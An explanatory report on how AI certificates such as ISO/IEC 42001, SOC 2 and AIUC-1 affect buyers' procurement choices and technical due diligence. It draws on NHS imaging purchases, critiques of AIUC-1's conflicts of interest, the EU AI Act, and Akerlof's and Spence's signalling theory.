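# AI certification in procurement: its effect on buyers' choices and on technical due diligence

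## How organisations buy AI and what a certificate tells them

A certificate is a written statement by an independent body that an organisation, process or product it has examined meets a named standard. Companies that sell AI systems increasingly show certificates and similar documents to banks, hospitals and public bodies. Common examples are certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work; SOC 2 reports, in which an accountant assesses a firm's controls over security and related matters; and certificates for AIUC-1, a newer standard for AI agents.

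Buyers encounter AI certificates during procurement, the process in which an organisation decides what it needs, invites offers, chooses one and signs a contract. Two questions are whether a certificate changes what the buyer chooses or pays, and whether it replaces or supports the buyer's own technical examination of the system. The second question matters because a hospital can have a seller's valid certificate and still not know how often the system will be wrong about its patients.

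### The gap between seller and buyer

A company that sells an AI system knows what data it used for training, which tests went badly and what it plans to change next month. The buyer usually knows little of this, a gap that economists call information asymmetry. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a paper on early warning systems that vendors control, describes the problem in the public sector, where purchasers often lack the capacity to evaluate what they buy and vendors invoke trade secrecy to avoid disclosing algorithms and training data.

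An outside auditor can narrow the gap without opening everything to every customer. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that full disclosure risks exposing the seller's technology while secrecy prevents outside scrutiny, and that an independent audit offers a way between the two. They also give a simple formula for the value of an uncertain investment in AI, which helps to explain why a buyer might pay more for a certified system:

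RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E(X) the expected return, σ(X) the standard deviation of that return (how widely outcomes spread around the average), and λ a measure of how much the investor dislikes uncertainty. In an invented example, a hospital expects a tool to save £500,000, with a standard deviation of £200,000. If its λ is 1, the tool is worth £500,000 − £200,000 = £300,000 to it. If the hospital concludes from a certificate that the standard deviation is only £120,000, the value rises to £380,000, although the tool is the same. The hospital is right to pay the extra £80,000 only if the certification body examined what made the savings uncertain.

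### Certificates, reports and declarations

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the standard vocabulary of the field, sorts statements of conformity by who makes them. A seller's statement about itself is a declaration, which many people call self-certification, while a statement by a body independent of both seller and buyer is a certification. A buyer's own checks are "second-party" activity, and the vocabulary has no specific term for a statement based on them. It also states that the assurance a certificate conveys "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees", so a buyer who wants a guarantee has to write one into the contract.

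Suppliers' declarations cost less than certificates and give buyers less assurance. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US standards agency NIST, write that buyers and regulators generally use declarations where a failure would do little harm, or where penalties and recalls can deal with bad products. Health services still use them for AI. NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2026) lists suppliers of AI tools that transcribe and summarise conversations between clinicians and patients. Suppliers declare their own compliance and upload the evidence, and a central team checks that the file is complete.

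A SOC 2 report comes from a different tradition, accountancy. It is an attestation report, in which a licensed accounting firm examines the seller's controls and gives an opinion on them. Sellers often call themselves "SOC 2 certified", and Linford & Co's *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?*, a guide from an audit firm, treats this as the most common misunderstanding its staff hear. According to Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, these engagements range from simple to complex, and a badge would wrongly imply that every firm had gone through the same examination. A buyer therefore learns little by asking only whether the seller "has SOC 2", and someone has to read the report to get the useful information.

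True certificates differ most in what the certification body examined. For management-system certification, auditors check that an organisation's documented policies and procedures meet the standard and that the organisation follows them. Product-level certification covers a particular product, and the evidence usually includes tests of it. Carnahan and Phelps use a coffee pot to show the danger of relying on a certificate that doesn't cover what the buyer needs to know. If the buyer wants to know that the pot is electrically safe, a standard that covers the cord but not the heating element will not help, however carefully the laboratory tested the cord. Similarly, a hospital may need to know an AI tool's error rate on its own scans when the certificate covers only the seller's procedures for managing AI.

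A certificate's value to a buyer depends partly on its scope statement, which lists the products, sites and processes the auditors examined. A seller with five products may hold a certificate that covers only two of them, and it need not mention this in its sales brochure. Buyers can check the scope of a management-system certificate because certification bodies publish it.

Accreditation is a check on the certifier. ISO publishes the standards jointly with IEC but does not certify anyone. Separate certification bodies do that, and an accreditation body may assess whether they are competent and impartial. Accreditation is voluntary, and ISO notes that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable. This arrangement is new for AI. Saxton (2026) reports in *A blueprint has to choose* that UKAS, the British accreditation body, granted its first accreditation to certify organisations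 against ISO/IEC 42001 only in January 2026, to the certifier BSI.

### One purchase, from need to monitoring

In 2023 NHS England gave £21 million to 12 regional imaging networks, covering 66 hospital trusts, to buy AI for chest X-rays and CT scans. A key function of the tools was to move urgent scans up the queue so that a radiologist would see them sooner. In *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025) followed ten of the networks through interviews, observation of meetings and 166 documents. Their account shows where buyers could use a certificate, although they did not set out to measure the effect of certificates.

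**Need.** The NHS networks wanted shorter backlogs and less strain on staff. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Emergency Medicine*, a consensus statement from emergency physicians, similarly advises departments to ask first whether the tool solves a real problem that nothing else addresses. Buyers cannot learn this from a certificate, but they may still require one when they write the specification. The NHS networks worked partly from templates shared by the national team and more experienced colleagues, and a line such as "the supplier must hold certificate X" can spread through a template to many specifications.

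**Call for bids and screening.** Before it could bid, a supplier needed a place on a national framework, a list of approved suppliers. To get one, it had to show that it met the requirements of the medical devices regulator and of data protection law, and that it held Cyber Essentials, a British certificate for basic cyber security. This kind of screening is pass or fail and can eliminate many bidders. *Learning from the Kenyan experiment* describes a 2014 Kenyan tender for hospital equipment, unrelated to AI, in which 30 companies submitted bids and only a fraction met the mandatory criteria. Evaluators did not assess the technical proposals of the rest.

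Requiring a certificate at this stage may exclude half the market, but it does not help the buyer choose among the remaining bidders, because they all have it. A researcher who looked only at the finalists' scores would wrongly conclude that the certificate had no effect on the purchase.

Each network received between four and nine bids, 6.6 on average. Panels of radiologists, radiographers, IT staff and others scored them separately on criteria such as clinical effectiveness and cost, then agreed on a winner. Some panel members told Ramsay and colleagues that they lacked confidence in their knowledge of AI and in their ability to tell the bids apart. Several complained of too much paperwork, some of it excessively technical. A short, official-looking document might carry more weight than it deserves in these conditions, though the study does not report that this happened. A certificate could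 also make little difference, as the equity requirement did. Every network had to consider equity, but interviewees said that this generally did not affect the selection, and some called it box-ticking.

In the textbook sequence, the buyer next carries out due diligence, examining the seller and its system closely before signing anything. The buyer can use a certificate to replace part of this work, for example by dropping its security questionnaire, or to direct it, by reading the audit report and testing whatever the auditors left out. In the NHS networks, much of the technical work came after selection, during preparation for deployment. Hospital and supplier staff ran the tool on past images, then put it in "shadow mode", in which it processed live scans while clinicians worked without its output. Any assessment of whether certificates reduce examination has to count these later tests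 too.

In the contract, the buyer can oblige the seller to keep a certificate valid and to report its suspension. The buyer can also set performance requirements. Lawyers who took part in the research for *Drawing Out Legal Risks* (2026) suggested that hospitals ask for error measures tied to concrete harms before they buy, then make continued reporting of those measures a condition of the contract. A certificate clause is much easier to write than an error-rate clause, and a tired negotiator may settle for it. The NHS contracts were already late. The programme expected signatures by November 2023, but the three networks that the researchers studied most closely signed in March, May and September 2024.

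The networks had to report data on the tools' impact before deployment and every six months afterwards, and seven of them struggled to produce the data quickly. Certification bodies also repeat their checks at intervals to keep a certificate valid, which they call surveillance. For a management-system certificate, they check the seller's procedures again, so they will not find out that the tool has started to miss tumours on a hospital's new scanner.

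This was a pilot with central funding and weekly national meetings. An ordinary hospital that buys alone probably examines less, so it has more reason to rely on a certificate.

### What an examination of the system would involve

Substantive assurance is evidence about how a system behaves in its intended use. For a triage tool, a thorough buyer would want at least the following.

- Tests on the buyer's own data. The hospital runs the tool on past scans whose diagnoses it knows and counts the errors. *Bridging AI Innovation and Healthcare Needs* (2025), which draws on work at a Canadian cancer registry, recommends this because nobody may have validated an off-the-shelf tool for the setting in question.
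- Error rates by subgroup. A tool that is right 95% of the time overall may be right only 80% of the time for a group that makes up a tenth of patients. Age, language and disability are among the divisions that *Digital self-management for chronic disease care* proposes for reporting outcomes. For scribing tools, regional accents matter too.
- Security testing. Specialists try to break into the system or make it misbehave. When Zoom's video service came under scrutiny for weak encryption, the company hired outside security firms to assess it, a case that Tomei and colleagues use to show what an audit can achieve.
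- Review of the training data. The buyer asks how much data the seller used and whom it represents. Sellers of off-the-shelf tools commonly give no explicit description, according to the cancer registry paper.
- Monitoring after updates. Performance can drift as patients and equipment change, and a new version can behave differently from the one the buyer tested. *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization* therefore wants contracts to settle who watches for drift and who validates each update before it reaches clinical work.

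*Paying for clinical AI* counts validation, monitoring and oversight as part of a system's full cost, along with the vendor's bill. A product-level certificate may be based on some of this work, typically done with the certifier's or the seller's data. A management-system certificate is more likely to show that the seller has a procedure for it. Neither normally includes a test on the buying hospital's own scans.

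### Choice and examination

A certification premium is any increase in price, sales or chance of selection that a certificate brings its holder. Researchers could measure it by comparing offers that are alike except for the certificate, or by following the same seller before and after certification. Better-run sellers may be more likely to seek certificates, so a simple comparison of certified and uncertified firms mixes the effect of the certificate with the quality of the firm.

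A certificate can displace the buyer's own examination of a system or complement it. Displacement, which economists call crowding out, means that the buyer runs fewer tests, puts in fewer hours or asks fewer questions than it would have for the same system without the certificate. A certificate is a complement if it makes the buyer's own examination more likely, cheaper or better directed. For example, the buyer might run a test it would otherwise have skipped, or use the scope statement to find what nobody has checked yet. Both effects can occur in one purchase. A hospital might drop its security questionnaire and use the time for a trial with its own scans, leaving its total hours unchanged. Studies should therefore record which activities the buyer performed.

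Examining suppliers less can simply save buyers from repeating work. If 66 trusts each ask one supplier how it encrypts data, 65 of them are duplicating a check. The NHS trusts in the chest-imaging programme had their own governance forms, and many could not or would not process paperwork in another format, which multiplied the work. A stated aim of NHS Shared Business Services' *Healthcare AI Solutions* (2026), a £900 million purchasing framework, is to "reduce duplication in procurement efforts". Participants in a workshop that informed *The role of procurement frameworks in responsible AI innovation* suggested that frameworks hold suppliers' compliance documents for all buyers to use.

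Skipping a check is sensible for a buyer if the certifier has already done it competently, and reckless otherwise. Encryption is the same for every customer, but an AI system's error rate depends on each hospital's patients. If a hospital doesn't test the system on its own patients, a fault that affects them stays hidden until it harms someone. Economists have modelled when a buyer should inspect for itself, but the hospital needs to know the certificate's scope before it can use such a model.

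The scribing registry is meant to save buyers work without replacing their own due diligence. NHS England shares the suppliers' evidence with buyers and expects them to use it in their own checks. *Ambient scribing in the NHS*, a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird, stresses that NHS England endorses none of the suppliers. Each NHS organisation must also prepare its own safety case in addition to the supplier's. Despite these rules, a busy practice manager might still treat a listing as approval.

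Some sellers advertise certification as a replacement for buyers' own reviews. On 6 October 2026 Aventra Group, a Malaysian technology company, announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in a press release, *Among the Giants* (2026), on LiveNews.co.nz. The company complained that procurement, legal and risk teams stall new software for months, and promised that its certified framework allows clients to "entirely bypass these multi-month vendor review cycles on day one". The release names no client that has done so and gives no figure for time saved, so it is evidence of what one seller thinks buyers want rather than of how buyers behave. A client that took the offer literally would also skip testing Aventra's products on its own data, which a management-system audit does not include.

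## What AI certificates examine, who holds them and who asks for them

Auditors for ISO/IEC 42001, SOC 2 and AIUC-1 examine different things, and none of them measures how often an AI system will be wrong when a particular buyer uses it.

### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation develops or uses AI. Clauses 4 to 10 require the organisation to define the scope of its management system (clause 4), get its leadership to adopt an AI policy (5), plan how it will assess and treat risks (6), provide staff and resources (7), carry out the plans (8), measure how well they work (9) and correct what goes wrong (10).

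Annex A adds 38 controls specific to AI, according to Centric Consulting's *ISO 42001 Certification vs an AI Risk Assessment*. They cover matters such as impact assessment, data governance and third-party AI. An organisation may leave some out if it justifies this in a "statement of applicability". Two certified sellers may therefore work under different sets of controls, and a buyer needs both statements to compare them.

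The audit cycle is the usual one for management-system standards. A certificate lasts three years. The certification body carries out a smaller surveillance audit each year and a fuller audit before the certificate expires.

No clause in the standard sets a minimum level of performance for an AI system. Suppose the maker of a chest X-ray tool decides that finding 80% of tumours is good enough. Auditors can check that it set the target, measured the result and acted when the tool fell short. But the standard contains no figure they could cite to argue that hospitals need 95%. Singh (2026), in *The Certificate You Did Not List*, urges AI vendors to seek certification but accepts that the certificate does not attest to "any specific model's safety, accuracy, or data provenance".

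### SOC 2

The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, sets the criteria for SOC 2. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) lists the five categories of criteria as security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every report covers security, and the seller decides whether to include the others. Despite its name, the processing integrity category may not cover an AI system's mistakes. For example, an auditor might confirm that every scan a hospital uploads gets a result, without knowing whether the results are right.

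A Type I report covers a single date. The auditor gives an opinion on whether the seller described its system fairly and designed suitable controls. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months. Suppose a seller requires that departing staff lose access to patient data within a day. For Type I, the auditor checks that the rule exists and that someone has the means to carry it out. For Type II, the auditor also samples people who left during the period and checks when their access ended. The Type II report lists these tests and any exceptions, which makes it far more useful to a buyer.

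The AICPA wants auditors to pay more attention to AI. In October 2026 it published draft criteria for SOC 2 reports with new "points of focus", including model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning (tampering with training data) and the management of training data. These are guidance, and auditors need not assess each one. Comments close on 15 January 2027, and Umesh reports that the new criteria would apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027, with early adoption allowed. Most SOC 2 reports that buyers receive before 2028 will probably follow the old criteria.

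The AICPA is also consulting on how a SOC 2 report should describe the examined system (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, 2026). Buyers need that description to see whether the audit covered the AI product.

### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is a product-level certification for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, such as querying a database or issuing a refund. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. According to a reseller's listing, Cabahu's *axigetik*, it has 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls. AIUC updates the standard every quarter, so these numbers may have changed.

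In *What is AIUC-1?*, Sigman (2026) writes that certification takes most organisations four to eight weeks. He works for Schellman, which sells AIUC-1 audits. AIUC's staff first look for gaps in the seller's policies, documents and safeguards, and help the seller close them. AIUC then attacks the agent to test for hallucinations (invented facts), prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in what the agent reads), data leaks, unsafe use of tools and harmful outputs. Finally, an audit firm reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent and the seller's practices conform to the standard.

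AIUC does the technical testing, and outside firms do the audit. Schellman was the first authorised auditor. BSI performs the "Operational Controls Audit", which covers governance, policies and processes. The US accounting firm Sensiba (2026) announced full accreditation in November. An audit firm's reputation does not show how good the attacks used in testing were, because the firm did not carry them out.

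According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that contributed to the standard, certification also requires quarterly red-teaming (attacks by specialists looking for faults) and an annual review of operational, legal and technical controls. This schedule is much more frequent than anything in ISO/IEC 42001 or SOC 2. Still, if a seller ships an agent with a new model the week after a retest, the new version may not be red-teamed for up to three months.

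One public example is aIQ Capture, an agent that interviews KPMG staff by voice to collect their expertise. KPMG (2026) announced in August that the agent had gone through more than 900 technical tests. A buyer would also want to know how many tests it failed, how serious the failures were, and what KPMG changed afterwards. KPMG's Aisha Tahirkheli told CFO Dive that certification "doesn't actually eliminate or provide immunity from risks".

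Sellers can meet some AIUC-1 controls with documentation alone. *What is AIUC-1*, a guide by the consultancy CompliancePoint, summarises two of the controls on catastrophic misuse as "implement or document guardrails". A document that describes a guardrail gives the buyer about as much assurance as a management-system audit would.

### Objections to AIUC-1 and the replies

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser, a security executive, criticizes the standard for not defining "AI agent", which lets the seller decide what counts as one, which agent to submit, and with which tools and data. A seller could certify a version that only answers questions and then sell a bank a version that also issues refunds. The bank's certificate would be valid, but it would cover a much less dangerous product than the one the bank bought. Zeltser advises buyers to find out exactly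 which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly retest.

The seller also picks and pays the AIUC-1 auditor. Sellers do the same for ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2, but an outside body oversees those auditors, whereas AIUC accredits the AIUC-1 auditors itself. For example, the accounting firm Aprio obtained accreditation from ANAB, a US accreditation body, to certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001 (CPA Practice Advisor, *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard*, 2026).

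Zeltser's main concern is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. He cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every step, and compares AIUC with the credit-rating agencies, which charged the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. By Sigman's account of the process, AIUC also helps the seller fix its gaps and then tests the result, so it is partly assessing its own work.

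AIUC's founders reply, in Zeltser's summary, that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would directly bear losses on certified agents. According to the notes to *AIUC-1*, a podcast interview with co-founder Rajiv Dattani and an auditor from Schellman, adversarial testing is also hard to make less rigorous, since an agent either passes thousands of attacks or does not.

The insurance argument has some force, and the rating agencies had no comparable stake in the bonds they rated. Its strength depends on facts a buyer would have to ask for. The podcast notes mention insurance "through Lloyd's of London", so other insurers may bear part of the losses. A seller may also hold the certificate without buying a policy. If an agent wrongly refuses loans to a bank's customers, AIUC loses money only if the policy covers that kind of harm. Neither reply addresses the seller's freedom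 to choose which agent to submit.

On 19 October 2026 the AICPA announced a partnership with AIUC. The resulting review combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026), and the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). The partnership gives AIUC-1, which previously relied on AIUC's authority alone, the backing of an established professional body. It would not by itself separate the testing from the insurance business. It may also increase displacement, because a buyer who already accepts SOC 2 reports without reading them could easily treat the combined report the same way.

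### What the schemes leave to the buyer

The table shows how far each of the three schemes examines the elements of substantive assurance that a thorough buyer would want. "Examined" means someone tests the system itself. "Partly examined" means auditors check the seller's procedures, or tests cover only part of the element.

| Activity | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on the buyer's own data | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |
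| Error rates by subgroup | Partly examined: procedure for assessing effects on groups | Not examined | Not examined |
| Security testing | Partly examined: procedures only | Partly examined: controls over the service, no attacks on the model | Examined |
| Review of training data | Partly examined: procedures for data quality and origin | Not examined | Not examined: rules for customers' data only |
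| Monitoring after updates | Partly examined: procedures, checked yearly | Partly examined: controls over software changes | Partly examined: retests each quarter |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. The AIUC-1 entry for subgroups relies on Sigman's list of tests. He does not present the list as complete, so AIUC may test some agents for bias. Controls also differ between certified sellers, for the reasons given above.

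The case for letting a certificate replace the buyer's own work is strongest in the security row. Prompt injection works much the same way for every customer, and few hospitals employ people who could test for it. If the certified configuration matches the one for sale, a hospital could reasonably rely on AIUC's tests of these attacks and limit its own security tests to its connections with the agent.

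### A certification catalogue applied to a real system

In *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, Graz researchers Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) used Fraunhofer's AI Assessment Catalogue to examine one system closely. The catalogue, produced by the German research organisation, is a long questionnaire about a system's trustworthiness. The system was RIOT, an art installation with a film whose plot changes with the viewer's facial expression. A webcam captures the face, and a small neural network classifies it as angry, afraid, calm or surprised.

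The researchers judged that four of the catalogue's six dimensions carried medium risk for this system, and they examined two of those four, reliability and fairness. They concluded that the system could pass on reliability with better testing and documentation, but not on fairness, because nobody had defined which groups to compare or how. The original developers had moved on, so nobody could fill the gaps, and the researchers had to assume which version of the network the installation used. They also found the catalogue slow and repetitive. It relies on documentation and never directly requires the assessor to look at the code.

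For the follow-up, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, rebuilt the network so that they could test and change it. The rebuilt version was right 54% of the time, roughly in line with the documents. It was also almost completely unsure of its answers. Its average confidence was about 27%, when a blind guess among four emotions would give 25%. The researchers measured the same thing with entropy:

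H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability the network assigns to emotion i. H is 0 when the network is certain and reaches its maximum, ln 4 ≈ 1.386, when it gives all four emotions the same probability. The measured value was 1.38. An operator could not have used the network's confidence to decide which answers to trust, and nobody could have learned this from the accuracy figures. The network tested was a replica, so the original may have behaved somewhat differently.

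The researchers then improved the network and its training data. Accuracy rose to 68%, above their 60% minimum, and confidence rose to 79%. They declared both dimensions satisfied, but the improved network was right only 46% of the time for people over 70. The researchers accepted this because they could not find more training images of older people, who were not the installation's main audience. They say other uses would require a fix. A care home that bought the network because of its fairness result would get wrong results for most of its residents.

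The exercise covers one small system, and the researchers evaluated their own work. It still supports the idea that certification can improve a product when the developers take part and the assessor runs tests. The benefit to a buyer who sees only the final verdict is far less clear.

The RAI Institute has also tested certification of a single AI use in finance, piloting its scheme at the Canadian lender ATB Financial. It reports that the pilot met both objectives. However, the institute was judging its own scheme and chose ATB for its mature AI practices, so the result is a poor guide to how an ordinary lender would fare.

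### ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act

ISO/IEC 42001 certification cannot settle a buyer's legal position under the EU's AI Act, though some buyers want a certificate because they expect it to. Under Article 40 of the Act, authorities presume that a system that meets a harmonised European standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This "presumption of conformity" applies only after the EU cites the standard in its Official Journal, and it has not cited ISO/IEC 42001, which is an international standard.

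Autischer and colleagues explain that ISO/IEC 42001 concerns the organisation, while the EU AI Act sets requirements for each high-risk system, including data governance, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. A company can therefore have a well-run management system and still sell an AI system that breaks the law.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have drafted a standard that matches the Act more closely, prEN 18286. It covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires from providers of high-risk systems. The "pr" marks it as a draft, which went out for public comment in October 2025. Conforming to the standard creates a presumption of conformity with the Act only if the standard is cited in the Official Journal, so a buyer should check for that citation. Even then, the presumption would cover only the provider's quality management, and the system would still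 have to meet the Act's other requirements.

Time pressure has also eased. An amendment postponed the obligations for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### Who holds certificates

Singh estimates that more than 350 organisations worldwide had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate by April 2026. The figure is rough, because it is based on press releases and certification bodies' public estimates, and the total has probably grown since. He also mentions tens of thousands of AI vendors. If both numbers are about right, fewer than one vendor in fifty had a certificate in April 2026, and a buyer who required one would have excluded nearly the whole market.

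The remaining firms would include some of the largest, since Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Anthropic all hold certificates. Buyers still need to check what each certificate covers. Amazon's covered four services when it was announced in November 2024: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. Singh estimates that certification takes 6 to 18 months, which a large company can absorb more easily than a start-up. If certified sellers win more contracts, their size may explain much of the difference.

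AIUC-1 holders announce themselves as the first of their kind to be certified. KPMG was the first of the Big Four accounting firms, and BlackLine says it is the first "agentic financial operations platform" (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). Such narrow categories suggest that there are still few holders. A holder need not sell the certified system. KPMG uses its certified system, aIQ Capture, internally, and the certificate may serve mainly to reassure clients who buy its other services.

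SOC 2 reports are far more common among software companies, but they are hard to count because sellers share them privately with customers and prospects, and there is no public register.

### Who asks for them

Singh reports that 83% of procurement teams at Fortune 500 companies, the largest American firms by revenue, plan to require ISO/IEC 42001 "alignment" from technology vendors by 2027. He attributes the figure to "a 2026 Gartner survey" (Gartner is a research and advisory firm) but gives no title, link, sample size or question wording. The figure should not be used as evidence until someone produces the original survey.

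Even if accurate, the 83% figure measures only plans, and a procurement team may drop a planned requirement when a favourite supplier doesn't meet it. Singh notes that alignment does not always mean a certificate, so a seller might satisfy such a requirement with its own documents, which amounts to self-certification. If all 500 companies had answered, 83% would be 415, more than the number of certificate holders he counts worldwide.

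Singh also describes deals that stalled in June 2026 because the vendor left the ISO/IEC 42001 line of a security questionnaire blank. He runs an AI advisory firm and names no buyer or seller. He says the buyers feared the Act's August deadline for high-risk systems. That may have been true in June, but the EU had postponed the deadline by the time his essay appeared on 4 September, so the pressure he describes may have weakened.

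Much of the other testimony comes from firms that sell audits. Sigman writes that enterprise buyers increasingly include AI governance in vendor evaluations, but gives no figures. Sensiba says that enterprises are asking AI vendors questions "that policies alone cannot settle". Both firms talk to many sellers and may well be right, but they profit when sellers believe these claims. Zeltser is more reserved, calling buyer requests the clearest reason for a seller to pursue AIUC-1 but giving other reasons to do so "even without that demand".

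A count of published tenders and vendor questionnaires would be much better evidence. Researchers could record how many name a standard, whether buyers require a certificate or accept an equivalent, and whether they have ever rejected a bid for lack of one. Until then, it is reasonable to believe that some large buyers ask about ISO/IEC 42001, but there is too little evidence to estimate what percentage do.

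### A proposal for certificates based on outcomes

In July 2026 the Digital Trust Council published *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026), which argues for a different kind of certificate. Its premise is that firms that invest in safety cannot prove it to customers, so the market does not reward them. It cites a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73% thought that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The survey covered investors rather than buyers of AI systems, though many buyers probably have the same difficulty.

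The paper uses public documents to score ten existing instruments. ISO/IEC 42001 gets "Strong" for assurance and for coverage of a system's life cycle, but "None" for evidence of real-world impact and for market signalling. Only the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss scheme, gets "Strong" for signalling. ISO/IEC 42001's "None" for signalling is hard to reconcile with Singh's stalled deals, because a certificate that decides who may bid is a powerful signal.

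Papakonstantinou and colleagues want certificates that let buyers rank sellers. An independent body would repeatedly evaluate systems in use, looking for benefits as well as harms. The certificates would have tiers, like those of LEED, the rating system for green buildings. Sellers could reach the lowest tier with evidence that many already collect, such as test results and incident records, but would need stronger proof of good outcomes for higher tiers. A hospital could then give more points to a tool with evidence of better patient care than to one with good procedures, though it would still have to check whether the patients in that evidence resemble its own.

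The paper answers two objections. The first is that nobody can measure all this yet. The paper argues that much of the evidence exists and mainly needs standardising. That is plausible for security tests and incident logs, but less so for benefits, since the paper itself says that no mature, widely adopted set of measures exists. The second objection is that this is a job for legislators. The paper argues that law sets a minimum and certification can go beyond it, and cites a Connecticut law of June 2026 that creates a pilot programme for independent bodies to verify AI systems.

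They concede more to a third objection, that buyers may not care. Many purchases depend on price, convenience, speed or brand, they write, and a signal that isn't part of purchasing rules, insurance pricing or similar gatekeeping is "informationally interesting but commercially weak". Their model is SOC 2, which they say spread because large customers began to demand it, but they give no source or data for this.

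A certification premium could come almost entirely from buyers making the certificate a condition of purchase. Certified sellers would then win more contracts whether or not anyone had learned something useful about the system. A rise in sales after certification therefore cannot show that buyers valued the information unless the researcher also knows which buyers required the certificate.

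## Economic theory: when a certificate replaces inspection and when it prompts it

In economic theory, a certificate can either reduce inspection or increase it. A buyer inspects when it is unsure enough that the result could change its decision, and a certificate can raise or lower that uncertainty. The effect depends mostly on what the buyer believed beforehand and on how easily sellers of bad systems can get the certificate.

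### Markets where buyers cannot judge quality

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explained how a market can fail when only sellers know the quality of what they sell. In his example, buyers of used cars cannot tell good cars from bad ones ("lemons"), so all cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owner of a good car, who keeps it. The average car on sale is then worse, so buyers offer less and more owners withdraw their cars.

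In Akerlof's numerical version, quality x is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so every car should change hands. But at a price p, only owners whose cars are worth p or less will sell, so the average quality for sale is p/2. A buyer values a car of that quality at 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p, which is less than the price. This is true at any price, so nobody trades. Akerlof counts the lost trade as a cost of dishonesty, in addition to what cheated buyers lose.

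A company selling AI software gains little by withholding a good product, unlike the owner of a good used car, who can keep driving it. Since buyers will not pay extra for quality they cannot see, the company is more likely to stay in the market and spend less on testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, describes this version of the problem, in which responsible developers bear higher safety costs while less cautious ones can make similar claims more cheaply.

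Akerlof mentions several remedies. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller. A brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by no longer buying the firm's other products. Licences and diplomas show that someone has reached a certain level of skill, if the body granting them is credible. If a certificate reassures buyers in much the same way as a brand, it should matter more for an unknown start-up than for Microsoft. Researchers could test this by comparing the certification premium for established and new sellers.

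### When a certificate separates good sellers from bad ones

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) argues that an employer can learn something from an applicant's education, even if education makes nobody more productive, but only if getting it takes less money, time or effort for productive applicants than for unproductive ones. Otherwise both groups will make the same choice and the employer cannot tell them apart.

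Suppose one group of applicants has a productivity of 1 and pays y for y units of education, while another has a productivity of 2 and pays only y/2. The employer offers a wage of 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive applicant who gets y* units nets 2 − y*, which is worse than the wage of 1 without them if y* is above 1. A more productive applicant nets 2 − y*/2, which is better than 1 if y* is below 2. If y* is between 1 and 2, only the more productive applicants get the education, so the employer's belief that it indicates productivity turns out to be right.

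Raising y* from 1.1 to 1.9 makes education more expensive without improving the employer's information. Similarly, a longer audit is no better as a signal if a shorter one already keeps bad sellers out.

If y* is low enough, everyone studies. When half the applicants are unproductive, this can happen at any y* below 0.5. No applicant skips education, because the employer would assume that anyone without it was unproductive. Spence concludes that there can be "stable prerequisites for jobs that convey no information". A certificate that every seller can afford and every tender demands would work the same way. Sellers could not drop it, even though buyers would learn nothing from it. A buyer who understood this would inspect as much as before, so such a certificate can displace inspection only if the buyer overrates it or wants it for a reason other than information.

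ISO/IEC 42001 may only partly meet Spence's condition that certification cost better sellers less. A careful seller that already documents its tests has less to do before an audit. But certification is also easier for large companies, and if size affects the cost more than quality does, a buyer mainly learns that the seller is large. AIUC-1 looks more promising because a badly built agent needs more repairs before it can withstand the test attacks. To check the condition, researchers would need to know what each seller spent on certification and how its system scored in an independent test.

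Signals can also fail when they have too few levels. If applicants in Spence's example can buy only one unit of education or three, one unit costs too little to deter unproductive applicants, and three cost too much even for productive ones. This supports the tiers that Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose. With several levels, a seller of a good system is more likely to find one that it can afford and that sellers of bad systems cannot.

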